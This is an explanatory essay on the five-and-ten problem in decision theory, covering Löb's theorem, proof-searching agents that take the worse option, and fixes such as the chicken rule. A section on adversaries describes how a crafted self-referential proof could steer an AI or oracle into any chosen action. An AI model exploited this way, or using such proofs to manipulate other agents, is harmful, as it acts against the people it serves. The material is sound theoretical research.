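# The Five-and-Ten Problem and Spurious Counterfactuals: Which Agents Are Affected

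## The problem and the question it raises

The five-and-ten problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose among their options. An agent, which may be a person or a program, can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It wants as much money as it can get and nothing else is at stake, so it should take the ten. Yet some agents that reason about their own behaviour find a justification for taking the five, and in the formal versions every step of it is valid.

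The wiki entry *5-and-10* on LessWrong, the web forum that hosted much of the discussion, gives an informal and invalid version of the argument, roughly as follows. Suppose I take the five. I know that I maximise money, so if I take the five, it must be worth more than the ten. Therefore I should take the five.

The same reasoning would lead the agent to choose the ten, a blank slip of paper, or whatever else it first supposed it would choose. "I maximise money" describes what the agent does once it has compared the bills, and the argument uses that description instead of making the comparison. *A Possible Resolution to Spurious Counterfactuals*, a post on the same forum, makes this diagnosis, arguing that an agent cannot learn what an option is worth merely by supposing that it chose it.

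The wiki entry also gives a second version, which starts from the opposite supposition. The agent reasons that the ten is worth more, so it will never take the five, and the statement "I take the five" is false. A false statement implies anything, so taking the five implies any payoff, however high, and the agent concludes that it should take the five. It goes wrong here because it knows it will not take the five. The entry adds that whether a given program is misled by either argument depends on what the program may deduce about itself.

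### Why self-knowledge gets in the way

Most models of rational choice place the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares this to playing a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen, and the player, who is not part of the game, can work out what each button would do and press the best one. An agent that is part of its own world is not given such a function. Its action is a fact about that world, so an agent that knows the world well enough will also know which action it takes.

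Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the simplest version of the problem, a deterministic program in a deterministic environment. The program will select exactly one action. We want to know what "would happen" if it selected another, but its own code makes that as impossible as 2 + 2 = 5. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible supposition a counterpossible. People reason easily about some counterpossibles. Soares and Fallenstein's example is P = NP, the conjecture (which most experts think false) that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. We can imagine how internet cryptography would collapse if P = NP were true, and that judgement would seem just as sound after somebody proved the conjecture false. Formal logic doesn't support the judgement, because in formal logic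 every conclusion follows from a falsehood.

Switching to probabilities does not remove the obstacle. The usual way to value an action is to work out what to expect given that one takes it. If the agent is certain that it will not take the ten, then P(ten) = 0, and

P(payoff | ten) = P(payoff and ten) / P(ten) = 0/0,

which has no value at all.

Humans take the ten anyway. Someone who knows that she will take it may have odd thoughts about taking the five ("I'd have to be blind"), but these do no harm because they concern the worse option. On Demski and Garrabrant's account, an agent in trouble is in the opposite position. It is taking the five, knows this, and makes absurd predictions about taking the ten. In the comments on the blog version of their chapter *Decision Theory* (2018), a reader reported being "selectively blind" when he considered an action he would never take. He did not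 notice that the imagined situation contradicted what he knew about himself. Demski replied that he thought many people shared this intuition, but that nobody had a formal account of how to be blind in the right places.

### Programs that contain themselves, and proofs about them

The formal versions need an agent that can refer to its own program. A program can reconstruct its complete text through a trick called quining. It stores most of its text as data with a gap in it, along with an instruction to fill the gap with that same data. Carrying out the instruction yields the whole text. The program therefore doesn't need to contain a complete copy of itself, which would have to contain a further copy, and so on without end. A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that the trick works in any ordinary programming language. An agent can therefore treat "the output of this program"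 as a mathematical quantity, like the millionth digit of π, even when the program is its own. Here A() denotes that quantity and U() denotes the resulting payoff.

The agent establishes facts about A() and U() by looking for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. A proof in PA is a finite list of statements, each either an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines by fixed rules. PA's formulas refer directly only to numbers, but Kurt Gödel showed how to give every formula and every proof a code number, so that "this number codes a proof of that formula" becomes a claim of arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* sets out the details. PA can therefore prove statements about what programs output and about what PA itself can prove. Logicians write □P for "P is provable".

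Suppose the agent wants to know what it would get by taking the ten. It will look for a formula of the form A() = 10 → U() = y, for some number y. The arrow is the material conditional. The textbook chapter *Conditionals* defines p → q as true if and only if p is false or q is true. So if the agent in fact takes the five, "A() = 10 → U() = 10" and "A() = 10 → U() = 0" are both true, because A() = 10 is false.

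A counterfactual is a different sort of claim from a material conditional. Because Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*, the material conditional "if Shakespeare did not write *Hamlet*, someone else did" is true, and so is "if Shakespeare did not write *Hamlet*, nobody did". His authorship does not settle whether the counterfactual "if Shakespeare had not written *Hamlet*, someone else would have" is true, and few people would accept it without hearing something about the other playwrights in London. An agent making a choice needs counterfactuals, because it has to know what the ten would pay even if it is not going to take the ten. If it does not take the ten, every material conditional that begins "if I take the ten" is true whatever payoff it names, so these conditionals give the agent no information about the payoff.

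### Löb's theorem

The last piece of logic concerns what PA can prove about its own reliability. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that if PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA proves P. A version of the theorem holds inside PA as well:

□(□P → P) → □P.

Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "if P is provable, then P" only for those P that it can already prove. The philosopher Graham Priest, writing for non-logicians in Inference (2021), explains why this is surprising. If the axioms of arithmetic are sound, whatever they prove is true, so the statement is true for every P, and one would expect PA to be able to prove it for every P.

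For 2 + 2 = 5, the assurance is "if PA proves that 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5". If PA could prove this assurance, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 2 + 2 = 5. So a consistent PA cannot prove the assurance. Since 2 + 2 = 5 is false, the assurance amounts to the statement that PA does not prove 2 + 2 = 5, so a consistent PA cannot prove that statement either.

Löb's theorem can also show that a sentence is provable. Löb was answering a question from Leon Henkin, who had asked whether PA proves a sentence H that is equivalent to the statement that H is provable. One direction of the equivalence is "if H is provable, then H", so by Löb's theorem PA proves H, even though nothing except its own provability seems to support it.

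The proof uses a sentence L, built by Gödel's methods, for which PA proves L ↔ (□L → P). Suppose L is provable. Then □L → P is provable, and so is □L, because PA can verify any proof that exists. Hence P is provable. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, which gives □L → □P. Adding the premise □P → P gives □L → P, which is equivalent to L, so PA proves L. PA therefore proves □L, and from □L and □L → P it proves P.

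An agent might satisfy the premise because of how it is built. If finding a proof of P makes the agent act in a way that makes P true, then "if P is provable, then P" holds. This is how a proof-search agent can end up with the five.

### Four terms from decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) values an action by what the agent would expect on learning that it had taken that action. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that this value is undefined for any action the agent is certain not to take, which is the 0/0 from above.

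Causal decision theory (CDT) values an action by the effects it would have according to a separate model. In the standard formal version, this model is a causal graph. One cuts the links leading into the agent's action, sets the action directly, and computes the consequences. This avoids division by zero, but someone has to supply a graph in which the action is a single, separable node.

A Newcomb-like problem is a choice whose payoff depends on a prediction of that choice or on what a copy of the chooser does. Soares and Fallenstein's example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. If the other program cooperates with fixed probability p, defecting is worth 2p + 1 and cooperating is worth 2p, so an agent using causal decision theory (CDT) defects. But identical programs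 make the same choice, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have cooperated and gotten 2 each.

When an agent has no experience of an option because it never picks it, the usual remedy is exploration. The agent takes each action with some small probability, whatever its estimated value, to learn its results.

### What the problem is for

Demski and Garrabrant discuss agents that know their own actions because the possibility exposes a confusion about what it means to work out the consequences of an action. The confusion appears even when everything about the world is known and the only task is to choose the larger sum of money. They explicitly reject reading the problem as a warning that advanced machines will one day take the smaller bill because of something they prove about themselves. Elsewhere in the survey, they describe a programmer who complains that a theorist's model would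 be far too slow to run. The theorist answers that nobody means to run it, and that the point is to understand something that will also matter for programs people do run. Demski and Garrabrant side with the theorist.

Demski also gave a more practical reason in the blog discussion. He remarked that someone unfamiliar with the problem might write such an agent by accident, and that something like it was once seriously proposed. The warning is valid, but it applies only to people who build agents out of theorem provers.

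Hardly anyone builds agents that choose by searching for proofs about their own source code. The AI systems now in wide use are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted in training. A reader raised this objection years ago in the comments on Patrick LaVictoire's lecture notes, *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, asking, "Why do we think that agents work deductively?" The reader added that nothing in the literature on AI or on human cognition indicates that they do. If the failure depends on Löb's theorem, and the theorem applies only to agents that reason by proof, the result may not apply to trained networks.

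The reply in that discussion was that researchers start with formal systems because theorems are easiest to get there, in the hope that the results will still hold with randomness and limited computing time. Some do. For instance, a version of Löb's theorem applies to searches that consider only proofs up to a certain length. But that reply supports applying the result to weaker provers, not to a network that proves nothing.

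Demski and Garrabrant distinguish spurious proofs from spurious counterfactuals. A spurious proof is a valid proof that an action leads to a bad result, but it holds only because the agent does not take the action. A spurious counterfactual is the more general failure, in which the agent's reasoning about itself wrongly rates an action as bad, so the agent avoids it, and avoiding it either removes the evidence that would have corrected the estimate or helps to make the estimate "true". This description does not mention proofs, and Garrabrant, in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, likewise treats the proof-based cases as one form of a problem that also affects agents built on logical inductors, which are programs that assign probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market among betting strategies.

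So the objection may be right about the theorem but wrong about the failure. Whether this is so depends on the kind of agent and on the answers to four questions.

1. How does the agent value an option it will not take? It might prove a material conditional, condition a probability distribution, consult a causal model or average its past rewards. Each of these is a stand-in for the counterfactual, and each can come apart from it in its own way.
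2. Does knowledge of its own choice enter that value? For the video-game player it cannot. Demski told one reader that the puzzle is already solved for an agent that thinks only about its environment and ignores what it knows of its own source code. The harder case is an agent with no such partition, which brings everything it knows to every question.
3. Can any observation correct the value? An agent that never takes the ten, and learns only from what it takes, will not find out what the ten pays. In the proof-based case further thought does not help either, because the agent's conclusion is true as stated.
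4. Is the failure forced, or only possible? An agent may be bound to take the five by the way it is built, or it may do so only after an unlucky start or under odd initial beliefs. A designer would have to replace the first agent's method of choosing, whereas the second might need no more than better data.

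## An agent that proves the five is better and takes it

Demski and Garrabrant demonstrate the failure with two short programs. The universe, U, runs the agent, A, and pays out whatever number the agent returns. The agent searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA) about what each bill would pay. If it finds a proof that the five pays more, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

```
U():
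    return A()

A():
    for each PA proof of length up to N:
        if it proves "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        for some x and y with x > y:
            return 5
    return 10
```

Here x and y can be 0, 5 or 10, and each program can access the text of both through quining. If N is large enough, the agent returns 5. This is surprising because the five does not pay more than the ten, so one would expect the search to find nothing and the agent to return 10.

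### The derivation, line by line

Let P be the sentence

(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0).

This is one of the sentences the agent is looking for, with x = 5 and y = 0. It is not obvious that P has a proof, but we can ask what would follow if it did.

1. Suppose that PA proves P, and that the proof is short enough for the agent to find.
2. Then the agent returns 5. It might come across a proof of some other sentence with x > y first, but that would also make it return 5. So A() = 5.
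3. The universe pays what the agent returns, so U() = 5, and the first half of P is true.
4. Since A() = 5, the statement A() = 10 is false, which makes the second half of P true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. Steps 1 to 4 only trace what two short programs do, and PA can trace them too. PA therefore proves "if P is provable, then P".
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The search succeeds, and the agent returns 5.

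PA has not contradicted itself here. From the text of U it can also prove A() = 10 → U() = 10. Together with the second half of P, this implies that if the agent takes the ten, U() equals both 0 and 10. PA can therefore prove that the agent does not take the ten, which is true.

It follows that P is equivalent to A() = 5, since PA can derive each from the other given the text of the two programs. The forum post *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* uses this to reduce the puzzle to a choice between a cup of coffee, worth 1, and death, worth −100, under the rule "if I can prove that I will choose death, I choose death; otherwise I have the coffee". A proof that you will choose death makes you choose it, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof, and you die. Nobody would accept that rule when it is stated so plainly. The agent's rule is equivalent, but the comparison of payoffs makes it look sensible.

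Löb's theorem in its usual form concerns proofs of any length, but this agent stops searching at length N. In step 5, PA can show only that P holds if P has a proof *within the limit*, which is a weaker premise than the theorem requires. In step 7, a proof of P longer than N would have no effect on the agent, so the argument needs a proof that fits within the limit. The bounded version of the theorem closes both gaps. It works because the proof has to include N, but the number of symbols needed to write N is far smaller than N itself (a million takes seven digits). The proof therefore grows much more slowly than the limit, and fits within it once N is large enough.

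Extra thinking time causes the mistake, because an agent whose limit is too small to find the proof takes the ten by default. Experience won't correct the mistake, since the agent always takes the five and never sees what the ten pays.

### How the problem came to light

Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who posted on LessWrong as cousin_it, proposed the ancestor of this agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). He wanted to explain how a deterministic program that knows its own code can still consider things it "could" do. His agent searches for proofs, up to a fixed length, of theorems of the form "A() = a → U() = u", then takes the action named in the theorem with the highest u.

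Slepnev tried it on Newcomb's problem. One box always holds $1,000. A second box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take that box alone, and nothing otherwise. In Slepnev's universe program, the prediction is another call to the agent. There are short proofs from the program's text that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000, so the agent takes one box.

Most of the theorems this agent relies on have false antecedents. Slepnev explained why this does no harm, and his argument also applies to the five and the ten. Suppose the agent proved that taking the ten yields 0. It can also prove, from the text of U, that taking the ten yields 10. Together these theorems refute A() = 10, and from that refutation PA can prove that taking the ten yields a billion. The agent would then take the ten to get the billion, so PA would have proved a false statement, namely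 that the agent doesn't take the ten. Therefore, if PA is sound and all these proofs fit within the limit, the agent never proves that taking the ten yields 0. This protection depends on the agent finishing its search before it chooses the action with the highest proven utility.

A comment under the post showed how fragile this was. The commenter imagined an agent that asks a module how probable various statements are instead of searching for proofs. The world pays 1000 for action 1 and 5 for anything else. The module assigns 99 percent to "action 1 leads to 1" and 99 percent to "action 2 leads to 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, and both statements turn out to be true. A reply in the thread said such a module can be "100% truthful and evil at the same time". Checking how often its statements are false would not reveal the problem, because none of them are.

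Slepnev described the corresponding problem for proofs in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). UDT, or updateless decision theory, tells an agent to act as its earlier self would have wanted to commit to acting, and Slepnev's agents were attempts to formalize it. He disliked the limit on proof length because it was an arbitrary constant unrelated to the agent's decision problem. But an agent without a limit still has to stop searching for proofs at some point, and it might stop at a "silly" counterfactual before reaching the serious one. If it acted on the silly one, it would make the antecedent false and the conditional therefore true. He added that nobody could say exactly what distinguishes silly counterfactuals from serious ones.

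Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, posted the following year as cousin_it (2012), presented an actual agent that fails, which the earlier work had not done. He credited Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. Two other forum users, Vladimir Nesov and orthonormal, had asked for a formal example.

In this example the agent does not search at all. Somebody hands it a proof. If the proof is valid and shows that some action pays u while every alternative pays at most u, the agent performs that action. Otherwise it works the problem out by its own means. Action 1 pays 5 and any other action pays 10. The proof has to talk about what the agent does on receiving that very proof, so Slepnev used quining again: a program Q produces the proof, and the proof refers to Q by its text. Q goes through all possible proofs until it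 finds one for the sentence X:

(A(Q()) = 1 → U() = 5) and (A(Q()) ≠ 1 → U() ≤ 5).

If X is provable, then Q finds the proof, the agent accepts it and takes action 1, the agent receives 5, and X is true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem X is provable. Q therefore finds the proof, and the agent gets 5 instead of 10.

In a comment on the post, Nesov explained how the trick works. An ordinary proof search stops at any proof that settles the question. Q is the same except that it ignores natural proofs and continues until it finds a proof of one particular sentence, which he called a bit of "motivated skepticism". Q's search ends even though that sentence looks false, because the agent acts on whatever Q finds, and ignoring the other proofs is enough to make the sentence true. The construction works for any action, given that action's real payoff. Slepnev concluded that valid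 mathematics can lead such an agent to choose anything, so a proof searcher that returns only valid proofs does not guarantee a good choice.

### When somebody else supplies the proof

Q can be separate from the agent. Nesov thought the example pointed to a new danger in "oracle" systems, which only answer questions. If you take seriously what such a system tells you, he wrote, "it can argue you into doing anything at all".

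Casper (2020) developed this adversarial reading in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*. He hypothesized that a highly capable system could still have a flaw in its decision-making that rarely or never shows in normal use but that an opponent could exploit. One of his candidates is a system that takes an action whenever it sees a proof that it will take that action. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists for whichever action the opponent prefers, and it doesn't matter whether the opponent presents the proof or the system finds it unaided. A discussion of a later post, *Pitfalls with Proofs*, explains that the opponent has to prove that the agent takes action X when shown this particular proof, not simply that it takes action X.

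The opponent has to produce an actual proof. Slepnev's Q takes exponential time because it enumerates everything, and he reported that he had tried and failed to write a version that builds the proof directly by following the steps of Löb's argument. A commenter sketched how one might do it. A larger assumption is that the victim will defer to proofs about itself. Casper supposed that a system would have to be taught to do this, and he warned that the lesson might not last. He also thought the flaw could be useful, since people trying to contain a dangerous system could use such a proof against it.

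### Defaults, search order and the length of proofs

Demski and Garrabrant admit that their example "slightly cheated". The agent takes the five because its program returns 5 when it finds a proof and 10 when it doesn't, not because the bills pay differently. Suppose instead that the agent takes the ten if it finds a proof that the ten pays more, and takes the five by default. PA can prove from the text of U that the five pays 5 and the ten pays 10, so this agent finds a non-spurious proof and takes the ten.

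The same honest proof is available to the original agent, but it has no effect because it has x = 5 and y = 10, and the agent reacts only when x is greater than y. A Löbian argument can't get the agent to take the ten either, because the agent returns 10 only if its search finds nothing, and PA has no short proof that a long search through PA's own proofs will find nothing.

A fairer design would look for a proof of any sentence that assigns payoffs to the two bills, then take the bill with the higher payoff in that sentence. The agent's choice then depends on which proof it finds first. If it checks short proofs first, it takes the ten, because it is very easy to prove that each bill pays its face value. Slepnev's post had already explained how this can fail. If the universe runs a long computation before it pays out the 10, the proof that each bill pays its face value has to follow the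 whole computation, so it gets longer. The spurious proof needs only the fact that the agent doesn't take the ten, so it can ignore the computation and stays about as short as before. Starting with the actions that seem to have short proofs is a reasonable way to save time, but a designer who has the agent do this may pick the wrong order without knowing it.

In a variant by Slepnev, the long computation ends in a payoff of 0 instead of 10. The five is then the better choice, and the agent might take it because of the same spurious proof. Its choice would be right, but nobody could tell from its behaviour that it had made the choice for no good reason.

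In a comment on Slepnev's 2011 post, a reader proposed using proof length to tell the two kinds of conditional apart. A conditional would count as silly if the shortest way to prove it is to prove that its antecedent is false (or that its consequent is true anyway). Slepnev replied that he could defeat any such test by tampering with the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a specific case against a related idea of Garrabrant's. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that action 1 pays 10. We believe that PA is consistent, so we would say that action 1 pays 10. But there is a short proof in PA that it pays 0. If the agent takes action 1, then PA has proved that action 1 pays 10. PA also proves that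 the agent takes action 1, so it proves that the payoff is 10, and hence that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory proves its own consistency. So if the agent takes action 1, PA is inconsistent and the payoff is 0. This proof of the wrong payoff doesn't rely on first proving that the agent won't take action 1, which PA can't prove if it is consistent.

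The order of the search can also prevent an agent from ever acting on a harmful spurious proof. *A different angle on UDT* describes such an agent, which goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to the outcome it is considering.

### Is the agent rigged?

Many readers suspect that the derivation relies on a trick. It needs the step "if P is provable, the agent takes the five". *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a post by one such reader, argues that there are only two ways to get this step.

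If the agent stops at the first proof that ranks the bills, a proof of P is not enough. The agent would also have to know that it won't first find a proof favouring the ten, and it can't know this without trusting that its own theory is consistent. If the agent instead searches only for P, the step is sound, but the designer has hard-coded it to look for a proof of one strange sentence and do nothing until it finds one. Such an agent either takes the five or runs forever, so it is no surprise that it never gets the ten. On this view, the puzzle depends on an ambiguity in "the agent proves P", which can mean that a proof exists or that the agent's search finds one.

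The logical point is correct, and people working on these agents had run into it before. In the comments on Slepnev's 2010 post, a participant wanted an agent to prove that it would cooperate with a copy of itself. Slepnev objected that such a proof must also rule out the agent's finding another proof of a higher payoff, which amounts to assuming that its proof checker is consistent. He added that Löbian arguments seem to need a search that doesn't stop early.

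Demski and Garrabrant's agent nevertheless fits neither description. It reacts to any proof that ranks the five above the ten, so it is not waiting for one odd sentence, and if it finds no such proof it takes the ten. The step goes through because proofs favouring the ten can't stop the search. That is a real asymmetry in the design, but it needn't be an artificial one. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, gives a reason why someone might build it in. Realistic agents can seldom prove that an action is the best one available. It would be more practical to give an agent a fallback option and let it do something else only if it can prove that the something else is better. Fallenstein calls such an agent a "meliorizer". If its fallback is the ten, we have the agent that takes the five. (An agent that merely looks for an action that is good enough escapes,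 because it never has to compare that action with one it doesn't take.)

The derivation applies even to the cautious-sounding policy of continuing what you're doing unless you can prove that a change would be an improvement. It applies when the agent is already doing the best thing.

This doesn't settle the matter for the even-handed agent, which takes whichever bill the first proof favours. A comment under *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* says that such an agent will probably find the honest proof first in simple cases, but that a spurious proof becomes more likely to win as the universe gets more complicated. Demski and Garrabrant go further and say that the shortest proof will be spurious if the universe is hard enough to predict. Comparing proof lengths makes this plausible but doesn't derive it, because the Löbian step still has to account for the possibility that a rival proof turns up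 earlier.

In a comment on Slepnev's 2012 post, Orthonormal asked whether one can write a universe in which an agent that goes through proofs by length is certain to find a particular spurious proof first. Slepnev didn't know. Another commenter made several attempts, mostly with universes that search for proofs about the agent and adjust the payoffs accordingly. Slepnev found gaps in the early attempts and questioned a step in the most developed one, and nobody filled in that step. So the failure is guaranteed for an agent that needs a proof before it will leave its fallback, but for an agent that treats the two bills alike, the thread established only that it might happen.

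A commenter on the sceptical post gives a different sort of reply. The commenter agrees that a breakdown is not inevitable and says that one usually has to alter an agent to cause it. But an agent that considers taking the five has to make sense of a situation in which it, a maximiser of money, has done so, and the commenter argues that breaking an agent on purpose shows how its design handles this. This is a fair defence of studying the problem, although the sceptic had asked about one step in a proof and said so in response.

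### The car that takes the slow road

*Agency and the Unreliable Autonomous Car*, Flint's retelling of the problem, describes an agent that bears on the sceptic's dilemma. A driverless car must choose between a fast road, which would get its passenger there at 1 pm, and a slow road, which would take until 2 pm. It considers three arrival times (1, 2 and 3 pm) for each road, which makes nine sentences of the form "if I take the fast road I arrive at X, and if I take the slow road I arrive at Y". It shuffles these sentences and goes through them one by one, looking for a proof of each that is under a million characters long. As soon as it proves one, it takes the road with the earlier arrival time in that sentence.

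On the day of the story, the sentence at the top of the list happens to be "fast road, 3 pm; slow road, 2 pm". Suppose this sentence has a proof. The car will find the proof, take the slow road and arrive at 2 pm. The second half of the sentence is then true, and the first half is true because the car doesn't take the fast road. By Löb's theorem, the sentence does have a proof, and if that proof fits in a million characters, the passenger arrives an hour late.

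This program gives no sentence special treatment, and the car misses the honest proofs only because it hasn't reached them yet. It finishes with one sentence before starting the next, so no rival proof can get in first, and the difficulty about stopping early disappears. An unlucky shuffle has the same effect here that Q's stubbornness had for Slepnev. The bad luck has to be quite specific. The sentence "fast road, 3 pm; slow road, 1 pm" would also send the car down the slow road, but the car would then arrive at 2 pm and the sentence would be false, so a sound theory doesn't prove it. If "fast road, 1 pm; slow road, 3 pm" comes first, the car takes the fast road because of a sentence that is wrong about the slow one.

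Flint anticipates the question of why anyone would build a car like this when it could just estimate the two driving times. One answer is that a car's own program affects how long a trip takes. A car that makes right turns very slowly should prefer a road with few of them. An engineer could add a special rule about right turns, but letting the car examine its own program and work out what matters would be more general.

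In the first version of the story, the car looked for a proof that each sentence was *consistent* with its model of the world. A commenter pointed out that the car could never find such a proof. Adding a sentence to an inconsistent theory leaves it inconsistent, so a proof that the enlarged theory is consistent would also prove that the original theory is. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory that includes arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The car would have gone through all nine sentences without choosing a road. Consistency would also have been a poor reason to believe a sentence, because any such theory leaves some sentences undecided, and both an undecided sentence and its negation are consistent with it. Flint changed the program to look for a proof of the sentence itself, and estimated about an 85 percent chance that the technical argument was right.

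Another commenter objected that the car has proved only that "I take the slow road" is equivalent to the sentence about arrival times, without proving either one. The two are equivalent, just as P is equivalent to A() = 5, and the equivalence alone would not be enough to prove either. But the car can also prove that it will take the slow road if the sentence has a proof, because that is how its program works. Together, these show that the sentence is true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem the car can prove the sentence.

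## Proof-search agents that take the ten

An agent that searches for proofs about its own actions can still take the ten, depending on what it has to prove before it acts. In the 2013 note that introduced the meliorizer, Fallenstein began with a simpler agent, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had described the same year. It has a fixed goal, G, and takes an action only after proving that the action achieves G.

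For the two bills, let G be "U() is at least 7". An agent with this kind of goal is a satisficer, which looks for an outcome that is good enough. It can prove A() = 10 → U() ≥ 7 from the text of U, so it can take the ten. To take the five, it would need a proof of A() = 5 → U() ≥ 7. If it found one, it would take the five and U() would be 5, making the conditional false. A sound theory therefore has no such proof. Spurious proofs don't mislead this agent because they are about actions it doesn't take, and it acts only on a proof about the action it takes.

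A maximiser has to prove what it would get from taking each bill, so one of its proofs is always about a bill it doesn't take. If it proves that taking the five gets it 5 and taking the ten gets it 1, it takes the five. The first claim is then true, and the second is vacuously true because the agent doesn't take the ten. The agent that cousin_it built in 2012 fails this way.

The meliorizer, which leaves its fallback only for an action it can prove is better, is vulnerable for the same reason. If its fallback is to take the ten, the maximiser's pair of proofs is enough to make it switch to the five. Although it doesn't have to show that its choice is the best available, it still has to assign a value to the bill it doesn't take.

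The satisficer avoids this, but a designer has to choose its threshold. With a threshold of 5, it may take either bill, since both count as success. With a threshold of 12, it can't prove that any action succeeds, so it never acts. To know that the threshold should be above 5 and no higher than 10, the designer must already have worked out most of what the agent is supposed to decide.

### The chicken rule

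Vladimir Nesov found a way to protect agents that do compare. If the agent can prove that it won't take some action, it takes that action at once. In a comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Nesov recalled working this out in the spring of 2011 as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". It became known as the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe".

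The agent in the post, which is joint work by Slepnev and Nesov, has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program ever stops. The agent can also use it to check whether a sentence has a proof, by asking about a program that goes through all proofs and stops if it finds one for that sentence. The agent reasons in a formal system S, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), and follows three steps.

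1. If S proves A() ≠ a for some action a, take a.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a number u such that S proves A() = a → U() = u. If there is no such number for some action, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest u.

Slepnev tested this agent on Newcomb's problem, with the same boxes as in his 2010 post. Action 1 is taking only the second box, and action 2 is taking both. The proof that the agent takes one box has two lemmas.

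*Lemma 1.* S proves that action 1 yields 1,000,000 and that action 2 yields 1,000. Both facts follow from the text of U, without any knowledge of how the agent works.

*Lemma 2.* S doesn't prove any other payoff for either action. Suppose it proved that action 1 yields 42. By Lemma 1 it also proves that action 1 yields 1,000,000, and the payoff can't be both, so S proves A() ≠ 1. But then step 1 makes the agent take action 1, so S has proved something false, which can't happen if S is sound.

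The agent therefore finds 1,000,000 and 1,000 in step 2, takes one box and gets the million.

The same argument works for the five and the ten. S can prove from the text of U that taking either bill pays its face value. If S also proved that taking the ten pays 0, it would prove that the agent doesn't take the ten, and the agent would then take it. The rule blocks the derivation that led Demski and Garrabrant's agent to take the five, because Löb's theorem needed the premise "if P is provable, then P is true", where P includes the claim that the ten pays 0. If the new agent applies step 1 to the ten before the five, a proof of P would make it take the ten and collect 10, so P would be false.

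Like the failing agents, this agent uses a material conditional to value the bill it doesn't take. The rule only keeps S from deriving that conditional from a proof of what the agent chooses. If S is sound, the agent never carries out step 1. S can't prove which bill the agent will take, because a proof that it takes the ten would also prove that it doesn't take the five, and the agent would then take the five, contradicting the proof.

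### What the agent has to assume

The argument requires S to be sound, which is a stronger condition than consistency. A consistent theory never proves a contradiction but may still prove something false. Slepnev originally wrote that a spurious proof would make S inconsistent, then changed this to "unsound" after a reader objected. S would be inconsistent only if it also proved that the agent takes the action it had ruled out.

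S can't prove its own safety. Lemma 2 implies that there is something S doesn't prove, and an inconsistent theory proves everything, so if S proved Lemma 2 it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. We can conclude that the agent will take the ten because we trust S, but we can't carry out that argument within S.

Step 2 also assumes that every action has a provable payoff. Slepnev called a universe that violates this assumption "unfair". This often happens when two agents reason about each other, since neither can prove what the other will do. A reader suggested counting an action's payoff as 0 when there is no proof of it. Slepnev agreed that this would work as a program, but would not call its choices optimal.

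Nobody can run this agent because it needs a halting oracle, which can't be built. In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012), Nesov gave a finite version and explained why the chicken rule works. The usual proof that no program can tell which programs halt uses a program that asks a supposed halting predictor about itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts. The chicken rule applies the same method to the agent's own theory.

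An agent without an oracle has to stay unpredictable to itself only until it decides. Suppose the honest proofs, which show that each bill pays its face value, are known to have length at most L. A search through proofs in order of length will reach them within some number of steps, N. If it also found a proof within N steps that the ten pays 0, combining that proof with the honest one would show that the agent doesn't take the ten. The combined proof would be only slightly longer than 2L. So before the agent looks for payoffs, it spends M steps, enough to cover proofs of that length, searching for a proof that it doesn't take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action. If the theory is sound, this search finds no such proof, so there is no spurious proof to find within N steps.

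An ordinary computer can carry out this procedure, given enough time, but the designer has to know L. When Slepnev put a long computation in front of the payoff of 10, he made the honest proof longer, and a designer who didn't know about the computation would set M too low. A commenter objected that M is part of the agent's program, so increasing it might lengthen the proofs about the agent and increase L too. Nesov replied that this doesn't happen in his example, where the honest proofs use only the text of the universe program, but he agreed that it could happen elsewhere.

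### Search order, and why something like the rule is necessary

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, asked what kind of self-knowledge leads to a spurious proof. The Löbian argument has to infer from the existence of a proof that the agent finds this proof and acts on it. An agent that knows nothing about the order of its own search can't always make this inference. If it could, the same reasoning would let it prove both that it takes the five and that it takes the ten.

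Benson-Tilsen therefore studied an agent that does know the order. It has an oracle but no chicken rule. For each action it has a list of possible payoffs, and it records the first payoff on the list that PA can prove for that action. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff, breaking ties by a fixed ranking of the actions.

For each action, the agent can record only the true payoff or the first payoff on its list. If PA proves any false payoff for an action, it also proves that the agent doesn't take that action. Every payoff is then provable for that action, including the one the agent checks first.

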